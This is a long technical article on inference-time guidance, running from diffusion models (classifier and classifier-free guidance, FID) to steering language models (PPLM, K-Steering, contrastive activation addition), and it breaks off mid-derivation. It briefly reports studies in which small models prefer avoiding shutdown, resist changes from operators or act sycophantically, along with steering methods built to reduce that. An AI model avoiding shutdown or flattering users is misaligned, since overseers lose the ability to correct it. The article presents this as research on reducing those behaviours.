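# What diffusion guidance research teaches about steering language models at inference time

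## Diffusion models, language models and the idea of guidance

Guidance is a method for controlling a generative model's output while the model runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. It pushes each sampling step toward outputs that satisfy a condition, such as "a picture of a corgi" or "a polite answer". The method developed alongside diffusion models, the neural networks behind most current image and video generators, and researchers in that field have measured in detail how guidance affects the quality and variety of the pictures.

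Developers can steer language models in a similar way. To keep a chatbot truthful or make it refuse dangerous requests, they can retrain it or alter its internal computation while it answers. Altering the computation takes less compute than retraining and is reversible, so it is attractive for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. How reliably it works and how easily an outsider can check it depend a good deal on the source of the steering signal.

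### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems refined. Training takes a clean image x₀, picks a step t at random between 1 and T, draws Gaussian noise ε (an independent random number for every colour value of every pixel) and mixes the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

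The coefficient ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so x₁ is a slightly grainy photograph and the final image, at t = T, is almost pure noise. A neural network receives xₜ and t and outputs an estimate ε̂(xₜ, t) of the noise ε. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over images, steps and noise draws.

Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeats one update until it reaches x₀:

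xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + σₜ z

Here αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁, z is fresh noise and σₜ sets its size. Each step estimates the noise, subtracts a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000, so one picture took a thousand passes through the network, though newer samplers need far fewer.

Jumping straight from high noise to a clean image would produce a blur, because the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise. Small steps let the sampler settle the coarse layout first and the detail later.

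That average has an exact formula, which brings in the central quantity of the field. The *score* of a distribution p is the gradient of its log-density, ∇ₓ log p(x): at every point x, an arrow in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive the link, which goes by the name of Tweedie's formula. If x̃ = x + σε is a noisy image and p_σ the density of such images, then

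E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

So the average clean image, given the noisy one, equals the noisy image plus σ² times the score. A network that predicts noise has therefore learned the score up to a known factor: ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂(xₜ, t)/√(1 − ᾱₜ).

### Guidance as an added gradient

The sampler described so far produces any image at all. To get a corgi, it needs the score of p(x|c), the density of images given the condition c. Bayes' rule gives p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x)/p(c). Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x, and p(c), which does not depend on x, drops out:

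∇ₓ log p(x|c) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(c|x)

The diffusion model already supplies the first term. The second is the gradient of a classifier, which points toward the changes to the image that would most raise the classifier's confidence in c. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used these two terms in a method called *classifier guidance*. They trained a classifier on noised images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the sampler needs gradients for partly denoised images. At each denoising step, they shifted the mean along the classifier's gradient.

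In their first trials the plain sum was too weak. The classifier gave the wanted class a probability of around 50 per cent, yet the pictures did not look like that class. When they multiplied the gradient by a larger constant, the probabilities rose to nearly 100 per cent and the pictures became recognisable. The constant is the *guidance scale*, written γ here:

guided score = ∇ₓ log p(x) + γ ∇ₓ log p(c|x)

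At γ = 0 the condition has no effect, γ = 1 is ordinary conditional sampling, and larger values strengthen the condition's effect. The right-hand side is also the gradient of log [p(x) p(c|x)^γ], the log density, up to a constant, of the *tilted distribution*. Lai and colleagues show that guidance does not in general sample from this distribution, even with perfect scores, although people often say that it does because the gradients match. Suppose the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.45. The tilt favours the first by a factor of 2 at γ = 1 and by a factor of 16 at γ = 4, so samples concentrate on the images with the highest classifier scores, and diversity falls.

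A separate classifier is a nuisance. It has to cope with noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one will rarely do. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also raised a suspicion about it: following a classifier's gradient looks much like an adversarial attack, the technique of altering an image so as to fool a classifier. Their alternative, *classifier-free guidance* (CFG), needs only the diffusion model. During training they blank out the condition at random, on perhaps one example in ten, so that a single network learns both the conditional and the unconditional prediction. Bayes' rule, rearranged, says that the classifier gradient equals the difference between the two scores. Substituting that difference gives

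guided prediction = γ · (conditional prediction) + (1 − γ) · (unconditional prediction)

For γ > 1 the second weight is negative, and the sampler extrapolates from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one and beyond it. The difference of the two scores behaves like the gradient of an implicit classifier that is proportional to the ratio p(x|c)/p(x). Ho and Salimans point out that this is only an analogy for learned networks, because the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any function.

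CFG has become the standard method. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative AI, argues that it produces better images because a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas p(x|c) has to account for the whole image. But *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still describes CFG as poorly understood, both empirically and theoretically.

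Papers use two conventions for the guidance scale, so reported values may need converting before they are compared. Ho and Salimans write the guided prediction as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so w = 0 is plain conditional sampling and γ = 1 + w. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) uses w for γ itself. A reported "w = 3" therefore means γ = 4 in the first paper and γ = 3 in the second. Classifier guidance scales also need converting when the model already receives the class label, as in some of Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments. In that case, a classifier scale of 1 corresponds in theory to γ = 2.

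### Scoring the pictures

The usual yardstick for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and keeps the network's internal features. A Gaussian fitted to each of the two clouds of features has a mean m and a covariance C (with subscript r for the real images), and the distance between the two Gaussians is

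FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID is sensitive to qualities that likelihood misses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ho and colleagues lowered FID from 13.51 to 3.17 by replacing the exact likelihood bound with the simple squared error above, although the exact bound gave better likelihoods.

FID gets worse both when images look wrong and when they all look alike, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish the two problems. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi et al., 2018) criticized single-number scores in general on these grounds and proposed measuring precision and recall separately. Most guidance papers use the refined version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019). *Precision*, a proxy for quality, is the share of generated images that fall within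 the region of feature space that real images occupy. *Recall*, a proxy for coverage, is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy. A generator that produced the same realistic image of a corgi every time would have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0.

FID has become less reliable as an absolute measure of image quality. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now get a better FID than real validation images do, but they remain clearly inferior to real images when compared using features from several different networks. This matters less for guidance, since the relevant comparisons hold the model fixed and vary only the guidance scale. Even so, an FID curve reported without precision and recall warrants some caution.

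### From tokens to text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they generate text from left to right and compute the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

To compute one such probability, the model first looks up a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for each token so far. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position, partly from that position's own vector and partly from those of earlier tokens, and adds the update to what was there:

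h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*, h. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final activation into *logits*, one number z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, P(i) = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token.

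An engineer can step in at several points along this route:

- The prompt, which changes the input and leaves the sampling steps alone.
- The activations, at one layer or many. A change here passes through all the later layers, and later tokens can pick it up too.
- The logits. The text version of CFG runs the model with and without the prompt and extrapolates between the two sets of logits.
- The draw itself, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the one that a classifier rates highest.

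Any such intervention changes the next-token distribution, and the standard measure of how much is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P puts weight where Q has little. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and steering raises "yes" to 90 per cent. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the steered distribution from the original is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Reversing the order gives about 0.51, so a paper has to state which distribution comes first. On neutral prompts, where steering should change nothing, the divergence can be used to measure how strong the steering is.

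### Where the analogy is weak

Ho and colleagues described diffusion sampling as a generalised form of autoregressive decoding, but the resemblance is looser when it comes to guidance. A diffusion sampler holds a complete draft and revises every pixel at every step. If guidance makes the draft implausible at step 600, the model can still correct it over the hundreds of denoising steps that remain. An ordinary language model can't revise a token after drawing it, so a bad token becomes context for everything that follows.

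Image guidance also differs from steering in what it changes. It moves the sample itself, in a continuous space where the model supplies a score. Tokens are discrete, so "yes" can't be moved part of the way to "no". Steering therefore moves activations, which are intermediate results of a single computation. A language model supplies no score for its own activations, so the first term of the guided score, which keeps images plausible, has no direct counterpart. Training also didn't explicitly teach the later layers to return an unusual activation to the normal range. Findings about images are therefore a source of hypotheses about language models, which experiments on language models have to confirm.

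*Masked diffusion language models* lie in between. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they generate text, starting from a row of placeholder "mask" tokens. At each step, the model predicts the masked positions in parallel, using context from both sides. The sampler keeps the predictions in which the model is most confident and leaves the rest masked for a later step. Some samplers also mask tokens again so that early mistakes can be corrected. LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch, performs about as well as the similarly sized autoregressive model LLaMA3-8B, and companies have built fast diffusion language models, including Mercury and Gemini Diffusion. CFG carries over to these models fairly naturally, but the score formulas above do not apply as they stand, because the tokens are discrete and masking is not Gaussian noise.

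In image diffusion, Wang and colleagues replace per-step classifier gradients with signals that they compute beforehand, one of which is a direction that they add to the diffusion network's activations. Language models present the same choice between a fresh gradient and a stored direction. *Gradient-based control* computes the gradient of an attribute classifier for each input and moves the activations along it. A *fixed steering vector* is a single direction v, computed in advance. The operator multiplies v by a steering strength α and adds the result to the activations of every input, so that h becomes h + αv.

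## Control by gradients from an attribute classifier

Since a language model has no complete draft to adjust, a classifier's gradient can instead change the intermediate results the model stores for all the text so far, before it picks the next token. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method based on this idea that several later groups used as a baseline. PPLM combines an existing generator p(x) with a separate classifier p(c|x) for the attribute c, an approach taken from image generation. The generator was GPT-2 with 345 million weights, which is tiny by present standards, so the results below are of historical interest. The algorithm is still worth studying closely because each part addresses a problem that any gradient method for text faces.

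### PPLM, one token at a time

Each layer of a language model stores two vectors, a *key* and a *value*, for every token it has processed. To compute a new position, the layer compares that position with the stored keys and uses a weighted mix of the stored values. Earlier text influences later text only through this cache, H. PPLM adds a correction ΔH to the cache before each new token, without changing the model's weights.

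The attribute score comes from one of two small models. The first is a list of topic words, scored by the log of the total probability that the language model gives those words as the next token. The second is a linear classifier with about a thousand weights per attribute, which takes the average of the language model's final-layer activations as input. With the classifier, the score should depend on the next token, but a choice among discrete tokens has no derivative. Dathathri and colleagues therefore pass a probability-weighted blend of the candidate tokens through the language model, which gives a biased estimate of the gradient.

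The procedure for one token is as follows.

1. *Forward pass.* The model processes the latest token with the cache H + ΔH, where ΔH starts at zero, and produces a next-token distribution.
2. *Attribute score.* The attribute model computes log p(c | H + ΔH).
3. *Backward pass.* Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, runs from this score back through the language model to the keys and values in the cache.
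4. *Update.* The correction moves a short way along the gradient. Steps 1 to 4 run three times for topics and ten times for sentiment.
5. *Second prediction.* A forward pass with the corrected cache gives a modified distribution p̃.
6. *Sampling.* PPLM mixes p̃ with the unmodified distribution p and draws a token from the ten likeliest candidates.

With g for the gradient of log p(c | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, the update in step 4 is

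ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖^κ

The step size η sets the strength of control. Dividing by the gradient's norm, separately for each layer, limits how much the step depends on the steepness of the score. With κ = 1, the setting used for sentiment, every step has length η.

Followed on its own, the gradient soon leads to what Dathathri and colleagues call "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". The attribute score climbs while the text drifts into regions where p(x) is tiny. In diffusion, the score of p(x) holds the image back from such regions. PPLM has two substitutes for it. The first is a penalty, with weight 0.01, on the KL divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token distributions. It is part of the objective, so it shapes the correction itself and discourages changes to the cache that would wreck the model's ordinary predictions. The second acts on the output:

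final distribution ∝ p̃^λ · p^(1 − λ), with λ between 0.8 and 0.95

If the corrected cache gives a bizarre token a probability of 0.5 and the unmodified model gives it 0.0001, then with λ = 0.8 the product is about 0.09 before rescaling, so the mixture makes the token less likely without ruling it out. The logarithm of this product is λ log p̃ + (1 − λ) log p, which has the same form as classifier-free guidance. However, a guidance scale above 1 extrapolates away from the unconditional model, while λ below 1 pulls back toward it.

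Too large a step size can make the model repeat itself. In one series of science samples beginning "The potato", the text stayed readable up to a step size of 0.04, but at 0.05 it broke down into the word "experiment" over and over. Dathathri and colleagues could prevent this by lowering η or by stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens. For word lists, they also corrected only the keys and values of the latest five tokens, which gave more fluent passages, and divided by the largest gradient norm so far instead of the current one. A passage needs only one or two topic words, and dividing by the current norm would push positions where no topic word fits as hard as the rest.

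PPLM can finish by reranking its output. It generates ten passages, discards those with too few distinct word sequences, and keeps the ones with the highest attribute score.

### What the gradient contributed

Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient and the reranking separately. For the topic test, they generated 420 passages per variant, using seven topics and 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on". Human annotators compared passages in pairs, with three annotators per pair, and rated fluency from 1 to 5. The sentiment test used 15 openings and added a classifier they had trained on different reviews.

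| Variant | On topic (human) | Fluency | Right sentiment (human) | Right sentiment (external classifier) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradient. GPT-2 seldom produces text about military affairs without steering, so ten ordinary samples include few relevant passages to choose from. For sentiment, choosing the best of several unsteered passages worked about as well as following the gradient, and it didn't reduce fluency, whereas the gradient lowered the fluency score by three-quarters of a point. Combining the two methods worked clearly better than using either alone.

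Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model, rose from 39.9 to 43.6 when the gradient alone steered the topic. The share of distinct three-word sequences barely changed. Even with reranking, the success rate ranged from 27 per cent for military themes to 69 per cent for politics.

The full method scored higher on topic than CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with control codes (56.0 against 50.0 per cent), but lower on sentiment (70.0 against 76.7 per cent). That was a respectable result for an add-on with a thousand parameters.

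Dathathri and colleagues also used PPLM to reduce toxicity by moving down the gradient of a toxicity classifier. This cut the rate of toxic text produced by adversarial trigger phrases from 63.6 per cent to 4.6 per cent. The change was much smaller on three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, where rates went from between 8 and 12 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent.

### Reweighting without gradients, and the cost of PPLM

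Repeated backpropagation through a language model is an indirect way to change one probability distribution, and within two years other researchers had published methods that change it directly. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's predicted probability, which is Bayes' rule applied token by token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) gets the classifier term from a small language model run twice, once conditioned on the wanted attribute and once on its opposite. It raises the resulting probability to a power ω > 1, so ω acts as a guidance scale in a tilted distribution over the next token. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes one model on desirable text and another on undesirable text, then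 adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model, giving z + α(z⁺ − z⁻). None of the three methods needs the main model's activations, and Liu and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-3 through a public interface that exposed only the top 100 token probabilities.

All three groups ran PPLM for comparison, and it did poorly in most of the tests. In pairwise comparisons, human raters judged 74 per cent of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 45 per cent of PPLM's. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large non-toxic prompts and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. This happened 52.0 per cent of the time with the unmodified model, 51.8 per cent with PPLM and 12.8 per cent with the largest version of their own method.

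Liu and colleagues ran this baseline to compare with their own method, so its result deserves some suspicion, but they did first search over step sizes and numbers of updates on twenty prompts. The result contrasts sharply with the earlier one on trigger phrases. One possible reason is that an optimised trigger is fragile, so almost any disturbance of the cache would weaken it. A control with random corrections of the same size would test this.

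The more lasting objection was that PPLM is slow. On GPT-2 XL, Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM with ten updates per token, compared with 0.060 for the plain model and 0.095 for their own method. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a continuation of up to 20 tokens took 25.39 seconds with PPLM and 0.094 seconds without it.

Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied PPLM to a chatbot and reported 148.5 seconds per token, too slow for conversation. They therefore used PPLM only to generate training dialogues, then trained small extra layers, under 1.5 per cent of the model's size per attribute, to reproduce its effect. The trained layers, which need no gradients at run time, took 0.123 seconds per token and also steered better. An external classifier found the wanted attribute in 70 per cent of their replies, compared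 with 50 per cent of PPLM's.

### K-Steering

Current gradient methods avoid most of this computation by shortening the gradient's path. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe K-Steering, in which the gradient passes only through a small classifier attached to one layer, not through the language model. The classifier takes an activation h and returns K logits, one for each behaviour, such as "empathetic" or "concise". It has two 256-unit hidden layers. Oozeer and colleagues train it on activations from the final token of labelled texts.

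At run time an operator names a set T⁺ of behaviours to encourage and a set T⁻ to discourage. With fₖ(h) for the logit of behaviour k, the loss is

L(h) = −(mean of fₖ(h) over T⁺) + (mean of fₖ(h) over T⁻)

The activation then takes N steps downhill, each shorter than the last:

hⱼ₊₁ = hⱼ − ηⱼ ∇L(hⱼ), where ηⱼ = η · dʲ and the decay rate d is below 1

The raw logits used here have no upper bound, unlike log-probabilities, which can't rise above zero and whose gradients shrink as the classifier becomes certain. The loss therefore doesn't limit how far the procedure moves the activation, so the schedule has to. If the gradient's norm never exceeds G, the activation can move at most ηG/(1 − d) in total, however many steps it takes.

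The classifier is also piecewise linear, because each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient therefore has the same direction throughout a region of activation space and a different direction in other regions. Extra steps can bend the path only where it crosses from one region into another.

Oozeer and colleagues train the classifier on final tokens but apply the correction at every position and average the loss over positions. The classifier handles each position separately, so averaging divides each position's gradient by the length of the text. As written, the algorithm therefore moves each activation less in a long text than in a short one for the same η.

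K-Steering has no counterpart to PPLM's KL penalty or its mixing of distributions. Instead, it limits damage to the text by calibrating the steering strength beforehand. In the main experiments, Oozeer and colleagues run a 12-step binary search for every combination of behaviours, typically over strengths from 0.1 to 1024. At each strength, GPT-4o mini rates the coherence of 20 outputs, and the search keeps the largest strength at which no more than one output falls below a threshold. This guards against strengths that work badly on average, but it can't catch individual inputs on which the chosen strength fails, as PPLM's penalty might.

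The tests used Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and two sets of questions that GPT-4o mini wrote for them, one for conversational tones and one for debating styles. K-Steering outscored fixed vectors in most single-step comparisons. On a small general-knowledge test of 171 questions, models steered with K-Steering had the same accuracy as the unsteered models to three decimal places.

When η was small, performance kept rising up to ten steps, the most that Oozeer and colleagues tried. With medium values, it peaked after a few steps. Large values quickly made the text incoherent and drove the score to zero. A good setting for one layer also does not carry over to another. In one test on Llama, the best strength was 0.7 at layer 4 and 25 at layer 27.

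A variant for removing a behaviour takes a single gradient v of the unwanted logits and reflects the activation across the plane perpendicular to it:

h′ = h − 2 (h·v / v·v) v

Subtracting the projection onto v twice reverses the component along v, whereas subtracting it once would only erase it. The operation needs no step size, so there is one fewer setting to search over.

Oozeer and colleagues estimate that K-Steering takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector. Even so, by their formula, one step on a model with 3 billion weights needs less than a thousandth of the arithmetic in the model's forward pass. Searching for a good step size and number of steps is more demanding, because each combination requires generating and rating new text.

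### Steering a small model toward accepting shutdown

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tests whether a gradient-derived method can move a model from avoiding shutdown to accepting it, a question closer to alignment than tone or debating style. Each prompt describes a situation and offers two answers, A and B. In the shutdown scenarios, one answer, STOP, accepts the shutdown, and the other, KEEP, leaves the process running. The experiment measures only which letter the model prefers as its next token, and Davaripour does not treat a preference for KEEP as evidence of a motive.

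The objective is the logit of KEEP minus the logit of STOP. Davaripour computed its gradient with respect to the activation at block 10, at the last position of the prompt, for 24 training scenarios with the answers in both orders. The next step sets the design apart from PPLM and K-Steering: Davaripour averaged all these gradients into one unit vector v and reused it for every input. The direction is therefore fixed. Only the decision to steer and the strength depend on the input:

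h → h − s ‖h‖ v, with s = 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps the steering direction fixed and uses a learned formula to compute the strength from each activation.

A guard controls the intervention. First, a separate detector estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown, and below a probability of 0.45 nothing happens. If the model already prefers STOP, nothing happens either. Otherwise the procedure tries the five strengths in ascending order and accepts the first that meets three conditions:

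- The preferred answer changes from KEEP to STOP.
- The probability of KEEP falls relative to that of STOP.
- The two valid answers together keep at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 0.02 of it.

The third condition prevents steering from counting as successful when it only spreads probability over irrelevant tokens. If no steering strength meets the conditions, the policy keeps the original answer. Davaripour chose this policy from 160 candidates using 240 training scenarios and froze it before the evaluation.

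The effect was very small. On held-out scenarios, the detector caught 72 of 96 shutdowns. With each answer order counted separately, 84 of the detected cases began with a preference for KEEP, and the procedure changed only two. On the validation set, it changed two of 39. Across all held-out shutdown prompts, the preference for STOP rose from 39.6 to 40.6 per cent.

All four changes occurred in cases about shutting down the model itself, not another process. In each case, the model had already chosen STOP when the same answers appeared in the opposite order. This suggests that steering changed the model's choice in cases that were nearly balanced to begin with.

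None of the 192 held-out control decisions changed, but the detector had passed only eight of the 96 control scenarios to the steering stage, so at most 16 of those decisions tested whether the steering itself does harm. Every accepted change went the right way, but this is uninformative because the guard accepts only changes in that direction.

Davaripour acknowledges that the study also lacks a matched baseline. The procedure gets five attempts at each prompt, and a random direction given five attempts might flip a few answers too. The model is a weak stand-in for the systems that make shutdown a serious concern, because it has only 0.8 billion weights and its answer can depend on which option comes first.

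Davaripour suspects that a single direction can't cover every form of shutdown avoidance and proposes learning several and choosing among them at run time. If this is right, the averaging discarded the part of the gradient that mattered. This explanation is still a conjecture, because the experiment did not include a fresh gradient for each prompt.

### A stated objective and a direction for each input

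The first advantage of the gradient design is that it requires an explicit objective. In K-Steering the objective is one line, and an operator can compute its value before and after each step to see whether the intervention worked as intended. To add a second goal, the operator adds a term. Dathathri and colleagues combined topic lists with a sentiment classifier in this way to generate positive text that was about winter, politics and kitchens at once.

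The second advantage is that the steering direction can depend on the input. A curt answer and a long-winded but cold one may need different changes to become empathetic, and a non-linear classifier can provide a different gradient for each.

Both depend on the quality of the classifier. Some classifiers generalise surprisingly well. PPLM's sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, yet it steered passages about potatoes and lakes. But when Yang and Klein used PPLM to complete 154 rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter, it completed none correctly. Its classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because that information is hard to extract from the final layer. Gradients can't steer text towards an objective if the classifier can't determine from the activations whether the text meets it. Even an accurate classifier can have gradients that raise its score without improving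 the text.

Steering can also adapt to the input without gradients. *IDEEA* (2026) selects a steering direction for each input by matching the input's activations to clusters, and it requires no training. The explicit objective of gradient-based control is harder to get by other means.

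## Fixed steering vectors and when they equal a classifier gradient

Davaripour obtained a fixed direction by averaging gradients. The usual method uses no gradient or classifier. It runs the model on examples of the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If the activations follow certain distributions, the result points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of the best possible classifier. If they don't, a little algebra shows how much the two directions differ.

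### Contrastive activation addition

The standard version is *contrastive activation addition*, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues developed it on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour. For example, one question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang. A model that consents counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes from its operators.

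1. Each question gives two prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, "A" or "B".
2. The model processes both prompts, and the experimenter records the residual-stream activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer.
3. The steering vector is the average, over all pairs, of the activation with the wanted answer minus the activation with the unwanted one.
4. During generation, the operator adds αv in the same layer at every token position after the user's prompt.

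An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations for wanted and unwanted answers. The pairing still matters because it puts the same questions in both groups, so topic and wording cancel. The answer letter cancels only if "A" is the wanted answer about as often as "B". At α = 1, steering moves the average unwanted activation onto the average wanted one.

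Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying every one with α = 1 and α = −1. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller model, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. Very early layers are unsuitable because activations there separate by answer letter but not yet by behaviour. For refusal, separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10 of the smaller model. Computing a vector takes under five minutes on one GPU because it needs only forward passes.

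On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, the 13B model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.45 at α = −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at α = 1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the corresponding probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered it slightly. Panickssery and colleagues kept α small in open-ended tests because large values degraded the text.

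CAA also assumes that a vector taken from a single letter at the end of a quiz question will work when the operator adds it throughout ordinary prose. In free-form answers, GPT-4's ratings of all seven behaviours moved in the intended direction, so the vector did transfer, at least on average.

### The gradient behind a mean difference

Let p₊(h) and p₋(h) be the densities of activations under wanted and unwanted behaviour. The *log-density ratio*

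r(h) = log p₊(h) − log p₋(h)

is positive where an activation is more typical of the wanted behaviour. Its gradient is a difference between two scores, as in classifier-free guidance, except that the unwanted behaviour takes the place of the unconditional model.

The ratio is also closely tied to classifier guidance. A classifier that knew both densities would give the wanted behaviour a probability q(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−r(h) − b)), where the constant b depends on how common each behaviour is. Differentiating log q gives

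∇ log q(h) = (1 − q(h)) ∇r(h)

At every activation, then, the two gradients point the same way. They differ only in length.

Now suppose that both densities are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. Up to a shared constant, the log-density of each is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) with its own mean μ. On subtraction, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel and leave

r(h) = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

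∇r(h) = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The right-hand side of the second line doesn't contain h, so the gradient is the same at every input and only needs to be computed once. If Σ is also a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that activations vary equally in all directions, then Σ⁻¹ only rescales the vector. The gradient then points in CAA's direction, and α absorbs the scale. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, derive the case in which Σ is the identity. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the same condition, that the two covariances are equal and spherical, for the mean difference to match the best linear classifier.

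A logistic probe, the most common linear classifier, sets q = 1/(1 + exp(−w·h − b)) with learned weights w. The gradient of its log-odds is w, while the gradient of log q is (1 − q)w. Zhao and colleagues describe Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) as adding w. Diffusion-style classifier guidance would add (1 − q)w, which points in the same direction but shrinks as q approaches 1.

In a two-dimensional example with μ₊ = (1, 0), μ₋ = (−1, 0), unit variances, no correlation and equally common behaviours, the weights w equal the mean difference, (2, 0). At the unwanted mean, q is 0.12, so the gradient of log q is 88 per cent of w. It falls to 50 per cent halfway between the means, 12 per cent at the wanted mean and about a quarter of one per cent at (3, 0). A fixed vector applies the same push at all four points, including the last two, where q is already high.

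K-Steering avoids this fading by using raw logits. If its classifier had no hidden layers, those logits would have constant gradients and K-Steering would reduce to adding a fixed vector. Any advantage its steering direction has over a fixed vector must therefore come from the classifier's non-linearity.

### When activations are correlated

Keep the two means and the unit variances, but let the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each behaviour. Then

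Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (5.56, −4.44)

while the mean difference is still (2, 0). The angle between them is about 39 degrees. The gradient has acquired a component along the second axis although the two behaviours have the same average there. The second coordinate is useful to a classifier because it reveals part of the noise in the first: when both are high, the first is probably high for reasons that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes much of that noise. A classifier that looks only along the mean difference makes 16 per cent errors, and one that uses the tilted direction makes 5 per cent.

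It is less clear whether the tilt also improves steering. At the unwanted mean, r is −5.6. A step of length 2 from there along the mean difference reaches the wanted mean and raises r to 5.6. A step of the same length along the gradient raises the classifier's score further, to r = 8.7, but produces an activation less typical of the wanted behaviour. It lands near (0.56, −1.25), where the density of wanted activations is only 30 per cent of its value at the wanted mean.

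Part of the disagreement comes from how one measures a step. A gradient is the direction of fastest ascent per unit of ordinary distance. Suppose instead that a step counts as long when it goes in a direction in which activations seldom vary, so that its squared length is vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The direction of fastest ascent becomes

Σ∇r = ΣΣ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

By that measure, the mean difference is the classifier's steepest direction for any shared covariance, spherical or not. The choice of measure matters because it amounts to a view about which changes do harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, object that plain vector addition implicitly treats all non-target features as isotropic. They choose the new activation by weighting unintended changes with the measured second-moment matrix of activations.

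### When the two behaviours have different spreads

If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the gradient depends on h. Give the wanted activations a variance of 1 in every direction and the unwanted ones a variance of 4, with the same means as before. Along the first axis, the gradient of r is

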